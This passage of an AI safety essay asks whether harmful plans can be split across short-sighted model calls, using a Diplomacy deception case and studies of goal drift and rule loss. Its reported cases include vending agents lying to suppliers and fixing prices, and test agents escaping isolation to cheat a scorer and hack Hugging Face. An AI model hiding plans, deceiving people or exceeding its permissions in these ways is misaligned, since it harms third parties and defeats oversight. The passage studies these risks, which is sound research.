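These were small experiments. The two with language models had only two steps each, so they show how the mechanism works but not whether it would work in a long plan. MONA also limits the model to learning strategies that look good to its overseer. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have learned a move like the one the Go program AlphaGo played against a champion in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder. If someone used this method for a harmful project, the chain would similarly be limited to plans the overseer could recognise as promising. MONA is designed to protect an overseer from a model's hidden strategies,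 and it does not protect other people if the overseer has a harmful aim.

### Five places where a goal can enter

Suppose a landlord wants the tenants to leave and uses a chain of model calls to manage the building. The calls answer letters, schedule repairs and draft notices.

The landlord could state the aim in the first instruction. The call that reads it then has the goal, at least as text, like the top worker in Ought's tree. That call could still be myopic and divide up the project only because that is its task. The calls below it need to see only their own pieces. The first instruction is the easiest place for an inspector to find the goal, and the call that reads it has a chance to refuse.

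The landlord could also keep the aim private and act as the coordinator, giving the calls small jobs such as listing the repairs due this month. No call then needs to be given the goal, but the landlord has to do the planning. If a model is the coordinator, it usually needs to be given the goal so that it can choose tasks that serve that goal. A model that follows a detailed procedure does not need the goal, because the procedure's author has already done the planning.

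If calls share notes, the goal may need to be present only briefly. An early call that is given the goal might write "Flat 4: lowest priority for repairs", and every later call that schedules repairs can follow this note without being given the reason. After enough notes like this, the scaffold could delete the original instruction and the work would still continue toward the goal. Someone reading the notes may not discover the goal, since each note could have an innocent explanation. Notes can also convey information without stating it, as the loan summaries conveyed nationality through their tone. Yudkowsky has made the related point that limiting how much text a system can attend to fails if the text it does see leaks information about earlier events.

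The harmful goal can be in a scoring rule even if none of the calls has that goal. The landlord could use a program to rate each repair schedule by how many tenants it is likely to drive out, and give the calls only the ratings. The calls would then choose schedules the same way the call in the earlier example chose option B.

A scoring rule can also create a harmful goal by accident. Suppose the landlord asks only for schedules that maximise income, and the forecaster has learned from past data that income rises when long-standing tenants leave and new ones pay more. The chain would then work towards driving long-standing tenants out, although the landlord didn't intend this and no call had it as a goal.

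Selecting among outputs requires even less of the calls, because they don't have to see the scores. The scaffold uses many calls to generate schedules and keeps the one that best serves the aim. For example, a plan might need a suitable output at each of 30 steps, and calls that know nothing about the plan might produce one a tenth of the time. With one output per step, the chance of getting all 30 right is 1 in 10<sup>30</sup>. With 50 outputs per step and a program that can recognise a suitable one, the chance is about 86%, and the process takes 1,500 calls.

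If a suitable output is hard to recognise, whoever writes the selection rule needs as much foresight as the forecaster. MAKER also selects among outputs, by voting, but voting cannot introduce an aim that most of the calls don't already serve. A scaffold that selected outputs by some other test could introduce such an aim without changing any prompts.

### Whether small roles make the whole safer

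Vaniver thinks that a system of myopic workers would be transparent. If everyone in a bureaucracy were just doing their job, an outsider could find out what was happening by following the official flow of information. Nobody would take over or set up a shadow bureaucracy unless someone asked them to.

However, somebody may well ask for a harmful plan. Vaniver also acknowledges that training does not produce such workers by default, because real employees have reasons to promote their own departments and tell the boss what the boss wants to hear. The loan experiment supports this caveat. A monitor read all of the rewritten application, which was the official flow of information, but ordinary training had still taught the model to pass nationality through it. Vaniver adds that a system built from myopic parts is not necessarily myopic.

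Meyerson and colleagues make a stronger claim for systems like MAKER. They argue that because each call has a small, clearly defined role, developers can limit what information it receives and what it can affect, which makes it easier to audit and control. They also argue that calls have less opportunity to collude because several work on each step independently, and that using small models for most of the work avoids some of the risks of more powerful ones. They suggest that this approach could reduce the risk of an uncontrollable superintelligence.

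They did not test these claims, though some are plausible. A single call with a harmful aim would have little power in MAKER, because other calls would outvote it. But calls to the same model can make the same harmful choice without communicating, just as they can make the same mistake on a hard step. If agents can read each other's work, they can also influence each other.

The claims also concern harm that starts with the calls. When the harm comes from the instructions, MAKER's error correction makes the chain carry them out more reliably. Suppose one call in 20 refuses because the work is harmful, and the other 19 give the expected answer. With a required lead of three votes, refusals would win on only about one step in 7,000. In practice they would not reach the vote, because MAKER discards answers in the wrong format. A small model with a narrow role is also less likely to detect what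 the work is for. The loan summaries and decisions show that outputs that look harmless separately can produce a harmful result together.

Auditing each call is also difficult because of what Yudkowsky calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. Checking that an output does a task is much easier than checking that it does nothing else. Running a program that solves a Rubik's Cube can show that it works, but not whether it also secretly transmits a signal. A call is fully short-sighted only if its output serves the task and nothing else, so it is hard to confirm from the output that a call is short-sighted. Christiano hopes to solve this with an overseer that is smarter than the model it checks and can see how that model reached its answer.

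### Good people inside a machine

Yudkowsky's objection to amplification, in MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, applies to any system in which no worker understands the whole. Christiano had described to him a system of people who each work for one day and pass questions to one another, with nobody aware of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment. In it, a person who knows only English follows rules for manipulating pieces of paper, and the room as a whole answers questions in Chinese.

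Searle used the Chinese room to argue that such a system does not understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks that the room can understand Chinese even though the person inside does not. If the room ordered a meal, the person's taste in food would not affect the order. Similarly, having good people each operate one part of a Turing machine would not make the machine good. Even if they were free to break the rules, they would not know when to do so, because they could not tell what the machine was doing.

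Christiano replied that a system goes wrong because some process within it optimises for the wrong thing. He wants to start with weak agents that do not optimise for the wrong thing, combine them in a way that does not introduce such optimisation, and repeat. He said he was not relying on the idea that a system made of good parts must be good. He agreed that well-meaning agents can still carry out harmful optimisation, and that amplification fails if they do.

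Yudkowsky also doubts that such a system could be very capable unless its workers were running a program they didn't understand. He asks how a series of workers who each start the day knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by the end, could invent Hessian-free optimisation. This is a method for training neural networks that nobody can use properly without understanding calculus. The workers could operate a Turing machine that ran a more intelligent program, but then the intelligence and the goals would be the program's. Yudkowsky compares the workers to an immortal dog trained to operate the machine.

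Christiano thought this was a disagreement about whether thinking can be divided, and proposed testing that on simple tasks. The answer also affects where a harmful goal could sit. If hard thinking divides into pieces that the workers understand, some workers may be able to notice what the work is for. If it divides only into meaningless steps, as in Schuurmans's simulation of a Turing machine, no worker will notice, and an inspector would have to understand the program to find the goal.

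### The plan and whoever carries it out

In a 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that the danger lies more in an effective plan than in the mind that produces it. He wrote that the work itself is consequentialist, not "the system that does the work." He suggested imagining a broken time machine in place of a mind. It has no thoughts or desires, but it always outputs actions that will lead to more paperclips. Its outputs would still be dangerous, because some very harmful actions would result in more paperclips.

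Ngo suggested that a system might be safer if it only wrote plans for hypothetical situations and did not try to achieve anything itself. Yudkowsky agreed that this would be somewhat safer, but pointed out that someone could describe the real situation to it and follow the plan. He also saw no obvious safety benefit in having people read a dangerous design and retype it into an email instead of letting the system send it.

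A myopic call that answers "What should someone who wants this do next?" is a small version of Ngo's planner. If its answer is effective and the scaffold acts on it, the harm is the same as if the call had the goal itself. Yudkowsky's argument seems right on this point.

Ngo's distinction still matters to anyone trying to stop the plan. If an inspector deletes the shared notes or corrects the scoring rule, a model that wanted the outcome would have a reason to undo the change, or to hide a copy of the notes beforehand, but truly myopic calls would not.

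### Goals that nobody put in

Selection can also give a chain a goal that did not come from any person or individual call. Yudkowsky warned that a large enough group of workers might, in effect, search for whatever wins its members' approval. He expected such a search to find ways to manipulate them.

Christiano later considered this problem in HCH, his idealised tree of people consulting copies of themselves. In a tree of 10<sup>100</sup> people, the ideas that spread best, like the persuasive messages that worried Wentworth, would have undergone far stronger selection than humans did during their evolution, and some of these ideas could be harmful.

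His proposed defence is a filter that examines the record of a whole computation. One version of HCH finds the best argument that the record contains something malicious, then judges whether the tree should reject the result in light of that argument. The people checking the record treat it as untrusted, whereas the people who produced it trusted one another's answers. The filter runs three times, and the majority verdict is used.

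Suppose each computation has a probability ε of turning malicious, and a check takes k times as much work as the computation it examines. Each check then fails with a probability of about kε. If the checks fail independently, the probability that a majority of the three fail is on the order of (kε)<sup>2</sup>. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and k is 10, the risk falls from 1 in 10,000 to a few in a million.

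The filter must be able to recognise the malicious idea. Christiano hopes that a universal system, in his sense, would have all the information that the malicious part of the computation has, including why its attack should work. The calculation also assumes that failures happen at random. If a particular input nearly always corrupts the people who read it, all three checks could fail together.

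## Which features of a harmful plan resist division into short subtasks?

A chain's calls have to achieve its goal, often against people who would stop them if they could. The puzzles that chains have solved involve no opponents. In the Towers of Hanoi, the rules never change, the whole position fits on one line, and a program can check every move. A harmful plan usually lacks these advantages. Other people adapt to it, the planner has to hide it, and results may come late or never. Some steps can't be retried, and one decision often limits another. The board game Diplomacy has all of these features, and AI researchers have built several systems that play it.

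### One secret promise

Seven players each control a European power just before the First World War. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, and their promises are not binding. Then they reveal their orders at the same time, one for each army or fleet. A unit can support another unit's attack or defence, including another player's, and an attack with one supporter defeats a defender with none. To win, a player must control a majority of the map's supply centres.

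Suppose a chain plays France and uses a separate call for each conversation and each set of orders. A German army is holding Belgium without support. In spring, France secretly promises England that a French army will support an English attack on Belgium in autumn. In return, England promises to stay out of the English Channel. The French army must first move from Paris to Picardy, which borders Belgium. Germany must not find out, because it could then order a second army to help defend Belgium.

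| Call | What it has to do | What it needs from the shared notes |
|---|---|---|
| Spring, talks with Germany | Turn down a friendly request to keep French armies out of Picardy, and give a harmless reason | Where the army is going, why, and that Germany must not learn the reason |
| Spring, orders | Move the army to Picardy | The promise to England, which is the only reason for the move |
| Autumn, talks with Germany | Agree to help defend Belgium | The reason France gave in spring, and the intention to break this new promise |
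| Autumn, orders | Support the English attack, if England has stayed out of the Channel | Both promises about the same army, which one to keep, and England's side of the bargain |
| Next spring, talks with Germany | Explain the betrayal | That Germany has seen the French order, so the old story no longer works |

For each promise, the notes have to record who made it to whom, which unit it concerns, when it is due, what it depends on, whether France will keep it, and who must not find out. A note that read only "promised to help England take Belgium" would not be enough. For each lie, the notes have to record who heard it and what would expose it.

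A call with less information can handle its own conversation well and still ruin the plan. The prompt in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) gives a negotiating model the board, the previous orders and the previous turn's dialogue with one other country. With only that information, the first call in the table might agree to stay out of Picardy. If the next call kept that promise, the army would still be in Paris in autumn, too far away to help England.

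*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a Meta system that used a central planner to keep its messages consistent with its moves. The planner used the board and the conversations to predict what each player would do, then chose Cicero's move. It passed a language model an "intent", which combined Cicero's planned move with a likely move for the player Cicero was writing to, and the language model wrote a message to match. Experts read messages from 126 situations and judged 93% of them consistent with the plan, compared with 83% without intents. In 40 anonymous online games against people, Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once.

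Cicero based its messages on the move it planned to make that turn. This made it fairly honest, but a message could reveal an attack to its target, so Bakhtin and colleagues used filters to reduce that risk. The French plan needs a record of what Germany should believe as well as a record of what France will do. Cicero may not have needed to be good at keeping track of both. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reassessed its play, and later researchers concluded from it that Cicero won mainly through better strategy rather than communication.

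Newer agents can keep both records in plain text. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold that lets ordinary language models play Diplomacy without special training. It gives the model the board, its country's goals, a rating of every other player from enemy to ally, past orders and a private diary. The diary could hold everything in the table above. However, the scaffold keeps the model consistent by showing it the whole situation, so it is not evidence that calls with little context could stay consistent.

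### Opponents who adapt

A coordinator that writes every subtask in advance has to guess how other people will react. If an English fleet enters the Channel after all, France should probably cancel the attack on Belgium, but a call instructed only to support England will still support it. AI rivals can be just as unreliable. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that, in a simulated year of competition between vending machines, GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price to the models running the other machines and soon sold below it.

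Opponents also make it harder to supply foresight from outside the calls. In a puzzle, a table of scores can replace looking ahead because each move always has the same result. Against people, the right scores depend on what they expect. Bakhtin and colleagues trained an algorithm on a version of Diplomacy without messages by having it play against itself. It was superhuman in two-player games but did badly with several human players because its style of play did not fit what potential allies expected.

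Voting can even make a chain of calls easier to beat. Suppose France can attack either of two cities and Germany can defend only one. France should choose at random, because Germany could exploit any pattern. If each call picks the eastern city 60% of the time, voting until one city leads by three votes will pick the eastern city 77% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten raises this to 98%. A scaffold could draw a random number instead, but its designer would have to recognise that predictability is harmful at this step.

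The best general remedy is to replan whenever something changes. Cicero recomputed its intents every time it sent or received a message, and it exchanged an average of 292 messages per game. Its planner needed both the board and the conversations each time, so this remedy requires at least one part of the system to have a wide view.

Opponents can also influence what a chain is trying to achieve. Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. The models then received news articles and emails that nudged them towards the other goal without ordering them to change. On a scale from 0 (no drift) to 1 (maximum drift), models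 with a plainly stated profit goal scored between 0.51 and 0.93, averaged over 20 runs each. A more emphatic prompt, which called profit the "one and only goal", reduced drift in every model.

Later models largely resist this kind of pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo et al., 2026) repeated the profit test and found almost no drift over 30 rounds in any model except the old GPT-4o mini. It then tested a setup closer to a chain, in which a newer model took over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 rounds, with the record of those rounds in its context. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Models that reasoned before acting did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to the original goal.

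This resembles what Sinha and colleagues found with running totals, where a record full of wrong sums made further mistakes more likely. The models Menon and colleagues tested all date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5.1's results suggest that current ones may resist inherited drift too. A scaffold can also leave out the old record and restate the goal in every prompt. That should help, but it shows the model the goal on every call.

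### Concealment across separate pieces

After one agent lies, everyone on the same side has to keep their later statements consistent with the lie. Ten statements to outsiders form 45 pairs, any of which might conflict, and a model call that checks only its own statement cannot find these conflicts. Concealment also depends on instructions about what not to say, such as not mentioning Belgium to Germany, and long-running agents can lose these instructions.

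A scaffold often saves space by replacing older parts of the conversation with a summary. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested whether agents still follow rules after this happens. Each agent received a rule, such as never sending email outside the company, then worked through a long series of ordinary tasks, and finally received a request that it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. Chen ran each of nine tasks three times per model and condition. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the agent took the forbidden action.

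| Model | No rule | Rule in context | Rule, then a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37 | 0 | 59 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48 | 0 | 59 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56 | 0 | 41 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 0 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| GLM-5.1 | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Whether agents broke a rule depended on whether it survived in the summary. In a sample of 81 runs, agents never broke a rule that survived, and broke 40% of those that did not survive. The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the model that acted on it. On a subset of the tasks, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of runs with its own summaries but in 53% with DeepSeek's. Summarising the conversation four times instead of once raised the violation rate to 78%.

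Violations of arbitrary company rules rose the most, from 0% to 50%. Violations of rules such as not reading secret keys, which models often follow without being told, rose by only 6 points. Instructions that conceal a plan are more like the company rules. The instruction to stay silent about Belgium makes sense only in light of the promise to England, so a summary of the talks with Germany could easily leave it out. Chen also cites Gamage (2026), who found that prohibitions weaken as a conversation grows, even if the conversation is never shortened.

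Chen's remedy is to keep the rule away from the summariser and insert it word for word after each summary. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to 0% in all seven models. In a separate test with three models, agents with the inserted rule still completed 99% of the actions it allowed. Two of the seven models hardly had the problem to begin with, so better summaries might be enough to remove it. (The same fault can also weaken safety, because an operator's instructions to keep an agent within limits may disappear too.)

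The remedy works only for rules that someone can write down, such as "Don't mention Belgium." A rule like "Do nothing that would make Germany worry about Belgium" is much harder to follow, because a call needs most of the plan to work out which moves and remarks would look suspicious.

### Results that come late or never

When a test fails immediately, an agent can fix the mistake before other work depends on it. *AutoVend* (2026) notes that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterwards, so mistakes in running a business take longer to show.

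*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) showed how badly early agents coped with this. Each agent received $500 and ran a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages, ordering goods by email, restocking the machine, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. Each of these jobs was easy. A person who tried the task once finished with $844 in cash and goods. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs but sold nothing in at least one of them.

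In Claude's shortest run, it acted as if its orders had arrived when they hadn't, so it had nothing to put in the machine. It decided that the business had failed, tried to close it, and then tried to contact the FBI because it was still being charged the daily fee. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when failures like this happened and when the agent's context filled up, so more memory alone would probably not have prevented them.

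Leading models have since improved on this result. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs (founded by Backlund and Petersson), simulates a full year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The best models work at a steady rate all year, with no sign of decline. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515.

Real customers have been harder to win. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which began in late November 2026, agents thought up their own businesses and tried to make a profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five businesses with $1,000 apiece for 77 hours. All 15 lost money, and together they made 12 sales. Most human founders would not make a profit in three days either, so this is weak evidence about what the models could do with more time.

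An auditor cannot observe some results directly. In the system that Ma and colleagues built, the manager can mark an item as untrusted until the auditor confirms it. An auditor can open a file or check a bank balance, but in a game of Diplomacy it cannot look up whether Germany believes France. The manager would have to keep "Germany suspects nothing" marked as untrusted until Germany revealed its autumn orders, when it would be too late to change the plan.

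### Steps that cannot be undone

An irreversible step prevents the chain from learning from a failed attempt, although a scaffold can still collect votes before anyone acts. Suppose a plan has ten important steps and the chain gets each right 90% of the time. If no step allows a second try, the chain completes all ten 35% of the time. If every failure is obvious and the chain can try each step up to three times, it completes all ten 99% of the time.

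Researchers who study Diplomacy can avoid this problem by replaying turns. Duffy and colleagues replayed single turns between 30 and 120 times to find out which prompts and messages worked. Players can't replay a turn, so France has only one chance to lie to Germany about Picardy.

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied how failures change as tasks get longer. They gave GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, and lengthened them by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks. In more than 3,100 runs, success declined slowly at first and then collapsed. The collapse came after very few additions on website tasks, and later on database and operating system tasks.

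Wang and colleagues had a language model sort the failures into seven types, and its labels closely matched a human expert's on a sample of 40. Planning errors were especially damaging because they often came early and later steps built on them. In one example, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before the transfer finished, so when the transfer failed, the agent had nothing to restore.

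They concluded that stronger models alone were unlikely to solve these problems. But much stronger models already existed when they published, and one of their example tasks, buying headphones online, needs only eight actions. Results from Vending-Bench 2 suggest that the task lengths at which their agents failed are out of date. It is less clear whether planning errors still cause most failures in the much longer tasks that current models attempt.

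A scaffold can reduce the danger of mistakes in irreversible steps by leaving those steps until last or rehearsing them on a copy. Engineers can copy a database exactly, but the value of rehearsing actions against people depends on how accurately those people are simulated. The manager in Ma and colleagues' system can also stop and ask a person for permission. In a harmful plan, that person would have to know about the plan already.

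### Decisions that constrain one another

France has to choose its autumn orders together. The army in Picardy can support England's attack or Germany's defence, but not both. Its support also counts only if the order names the move that the English fleet makes. If a separate call wrote the order for each French unit, the set could fail even if every order looked sensible.

Invalid support orders were one of the main weaknesses of Duffy and colleagues' agents in early experiments. In the main tests, models gave invalid orders of any type between 6% and 14% of the time. Better prompts made a small model's support orders succeed 18% more often.

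Promises also limit later moves. OpenAI's o3 stayed on good terms with other players even when its army was large. It scored 3.1 points more than Kimi K2 when the models couldn't exchange messages, but only 0.65 points more when they could, a difference that could easily have been chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that good relations made o3 less likely to take territory from its allies. A chain meant to betray an ally would have to overcome this tendency in the call that wrote the orders.

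When several agents share a task, they often fail to pass on information about such constraints. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) sorts the failures found in about 150 records of agents working together into 14 types. Some came from poor instructions or inadequate checking. Others came from poor coordination, such as withholding information that another agent needed, ignoring what another agent had written, or not asking about an unclear instruction. Stronger models should make some of these mistakes less often. But a chain meant to hide the overall plan from the model leaves information out of each call on purpose, and a stronger model can't use information that isn't in its context.

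The best remedy is to put closely linked decisions in the same call and divide the work only where few constraints link the parts. In Diplomacy, one call could produce all of France's orders with every current promise in its context. This works well in a game with a few dozen units. In a large project, the linked decisions may not fit in one call, and somebody has to work out which decisions are linked.

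### The trade-off between context and ignorance

Nearly all of these remedies show the model more of the plan in at least one call. This helps the model do that subtask well, but also makes it more likely to recognise a harmful purpose and refuse to help. Someone who hides the wider plan in every call to avoid a refusal can't use these remedies.

Withholding the plan from a call can even help for a while. France's scaffold could give the call that writes to Germany only the cover story that the army is in Picardy to protect Belgium, and present it as true. The call would repeat this without any sign of lying. But if Germany then asked France to show good faith by moving the army back to Paris, the cover story would give the call little reason to refuse. For a convincing refusal, the scaffold would have to add at least that the army has to stay, and it would have to reveal more of the plan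 as Germany asked more questions.

The strength of this trade-off depends on the plan. If a harmful project consists mostly of routine steps that nobody opposes, a model can complete each step competently with little context about the project. The trade-off is much stronger for a plan that requires deceiving alert people for months. Even then, only the coordinator may need to see the whole plan, and if the coordinator is a person, the model may never receive enough context to refuse.

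Recognising a harmful plan also does not prevent harm if the model is willing to go along with it. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower amounts. Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments, which later calls in a chain could follow.

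These models worked in a simulation that scored them only on their bank balance, and they might behave better in a real business. Their willingness also varied with the type of misconduct and the version of the model. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing agreements in all six of its competitive games. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part, but it still lied to suppliers and refused to refund customers. Forcing a harmful plan to use calls with more context therefore helps only if the model objects to that kind of harm.

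## What do incidents involving many AI agents show?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, although nobody had told them to. OpenAI was giving the agents a hacking test and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and those messages led to the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how they organised the work. Cotra and another METR staff member carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

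Many of these agents ran for days, much longer than the calls in MAKER. But each had a limited budget and stopped for good when it ran out. A long project therefore depended on what agents wrote down for their successors.

### An impossible test

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks seem impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Agents were more likely to join the discussion if OpenAI let them reason for longer.

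On July 8, an agent that had decided its task was impossible found that it could leave messages in a store of software packages that all the agents used, and it asked for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task. But from reading the paper that introduced ExploitGym, they had concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of each run and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for a general way to get past the check they expected.

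Adding agents did not correct this mistake because they had all read the same paper and drawn the same wrong conclusion. Voting does not help with a hard step for the same reason. The direct way to test the conclusion was to submit a flag, but doing so ended the agent's run before it could tell the others what had happened.

### From founder to successor

About ten hours after the founder set up the message board, another agent introduced itself there and asked for the founder's notes. It had the same task and a much larger remaining budget. The founder reasoned that this agent could take over the research, and posted a file of its findings and current projects. The successor learned from the file that the founder had already inspected one part of the system, so it did not have to repeat that work.

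This was a better handover than most of those in Ought's relay. The file recorded what the founder had tried and what was left to do. The two agents may also have needed fewer words than two people would. METR often saw agents understand messages that seemed to contain too little context, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. However, the founder also passed on its false belief that the check existed.

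The successor then divided the search for a cheat into several projects and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from close to 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11, when other coordinators were busier. Agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on. METR examined 30 randomly chosen runs and found that nine had received work traced back to the successor. Because the sample was small, the true share could be from about 17% to 48%.

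One of these projects outlasted some of the agents working on it. Agents near the end of their budgets had first tried to get information about the scoring to the board after they submitted their work, but interest faded after a few attempts. The successor read the reports, put other agents in charge of continuing the project, and told them to recruit more volunteers whose budgets were nearly gone. After several failures, a recruit helped by a number of other agents sent back part of the command that started the scorer. By then the recruit had submitted its work and stopped, but later agents used the result to plan further experiments.

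The agents here had to persuade each other, whereas a scaffold can end a call without an agent's consent. One agent hesitated to give up its very large remaining budget for an experiment. Others urged it to go ahead, and it eventually concluded that its own chances were probably close to zero anyway.

Cursor's engineers had designed their hierarchy of planners and workers, whereas these agents built theirs during the test. An ordinary model might not do the same. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. OpenAI intended the agents to collaborate through an official tool, but some had already learned during training to leave each other messages in shared systems.

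### Owners, vetoes and mailboxes

The agents needed rules to avoid undoing each other's work. They adopted the words HOLD, STOP and VETO to ask others to wait or to block a proposal, and they named an owner for some shared files.

In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared from shared storage, and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated because the team had agreed that only the owner would upload it. The agent looked up how long an agent had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown and uploaded the copy when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked it.

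At other times the rules did little. One agent proposed a riskier action and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, which was too short for anyone to reply. Another asked for a hold on a shared project but found that somebody had changed it anyway. On July 13, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. After that, at least 19 agents began using digital signatures to prove who had written a message. They signed 429 messages that day, although at least one agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

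The board also grew too long to read easily, like the ten-page document that Ought's relay players used. The list of message titles alone soon came to 14 megabytes. One agent created a personal mailbox to keep its messages separate, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently came up with the same idea independently, and this time the practice spread. The agents could therefore improve how they divided the work, but they took more than a day to fix a problem that a human designer might have anticipated.

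### Notes that survived a reset

The systems that ran the agents sometimes crashed and restarted from an earlier state. Each reset erased an agent's memory of recent work, but anything it had written on the board remained. One agent noticed messages under its own name that it did not remember sending. Others began saving copies of their notes on the board in case of a reset. METR estimates that resets erased only 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the board, so the notes mattered more for passing work between agents than for restoring lost memories.

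Agents had communicated through the same software store before this board existed, starting in May. In early July they disrupted the store so badly that OpenAI replaced it, which erased all the messages. Within two days, a new set of agents had started leaving messages again. Erasing the notes would stop a chain of short-sighted calls whose goal existed only in those notes, but it did not stop these agents, because each one's own test gave it a reason to cheat and their training had made them likely to look for each other.

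Agents could also use notes they had not helped write. According to OpenAI, on July 19 agents running a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access.

### How the attack spread and faded

The attack on Hugging Face began as a side project. On July 9, the founder found a data set there that it thought might be useful but could not open, and asked whether anyone had login details. In response, another agent found working ones the next day. Early on July 11, the same agent found a way to obtain data from Hugging Face's servers. A second agent confirmed the discovery and shared it, and hundreds of agents left their other projects to join in. That afternoon, a third agent gained deeper access and began assigning others to separate parts of the attack. None of these agents intended to attack the company when they began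 their tests.

More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined. METR had a model classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their reasoning during the busiest hour for joining. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. Most agents therefore already had the aim and did not need a coordinator to give it to them.

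At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the runs ended at the same moment, probably because something outside the group stopped them. By early that morning, all 11 agents that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. Activity then fell sharply, and Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

This could suggest that the group depended on its coordinators, but many ordinary participants stopped at the same time, and the rest had less reason to continue because the attack had not produced the scoring information the agents wanted. Some of the remaining agents could also still carry out a joint project. On July 13, they gained administrator access to OpenAI's software store, with a different agent doing much of the coordinating.

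By the end of the period METR studied, the agents had not found a general way to get past the scorer. METR thinks they got some intermediate results that a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, partly because some experiments required an agent to risk its own run. METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

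### What the agents knew

The attack is good evidence that agents with limited runs can continue each other's work on a long project, but not that a dangerous plan can succeed when no worker knows about it. Many of the runs contained millions of tokens, the board was open to every agent that found it, and agents often wrote that the attack was outside the task OpenAI had given them. One acknowledged this and went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

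In the previous section's terms, this plan gave its workers plenty of context and a chance to refuse, but few refused. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, and another that kept attacking but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private data set. The agent that had found the login details vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the message was never sent. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

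The agents' willingness to break into other systems also depended on how OpenAI set up the test. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI ran the test with the instructions and software from its coding product, and the tendency fell to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI also found that its automatic reviewer, a model that checks an agent's actions before they take effect, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it was tried on. Many individual steps were plainly harmful, so a monitor could have caught this attack without understanding the overall plan.

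### The limits of the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period they could examine, agreed with them on seven questions, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. METR says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, though it stands by its conclusions.

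The investigators had nearly all the relevant data. When they picked 100 messages at random, they could trace 99 to an agent in their set of about 1,300 records. The records were far too long to read in full, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the two models in the attack. It made errors that they were slow to notice, and its analysis often reflected the agents' point of view. METR warns that this analysis may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were. The figures on delegation come from the same analysis, so they may be affected too.

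The investigators also had no access to the internal model, so they could not repeat the tests on it with the message board removed. That would have been the best way to find out how much the agents gained by working together.

### An aim that the workers did not have

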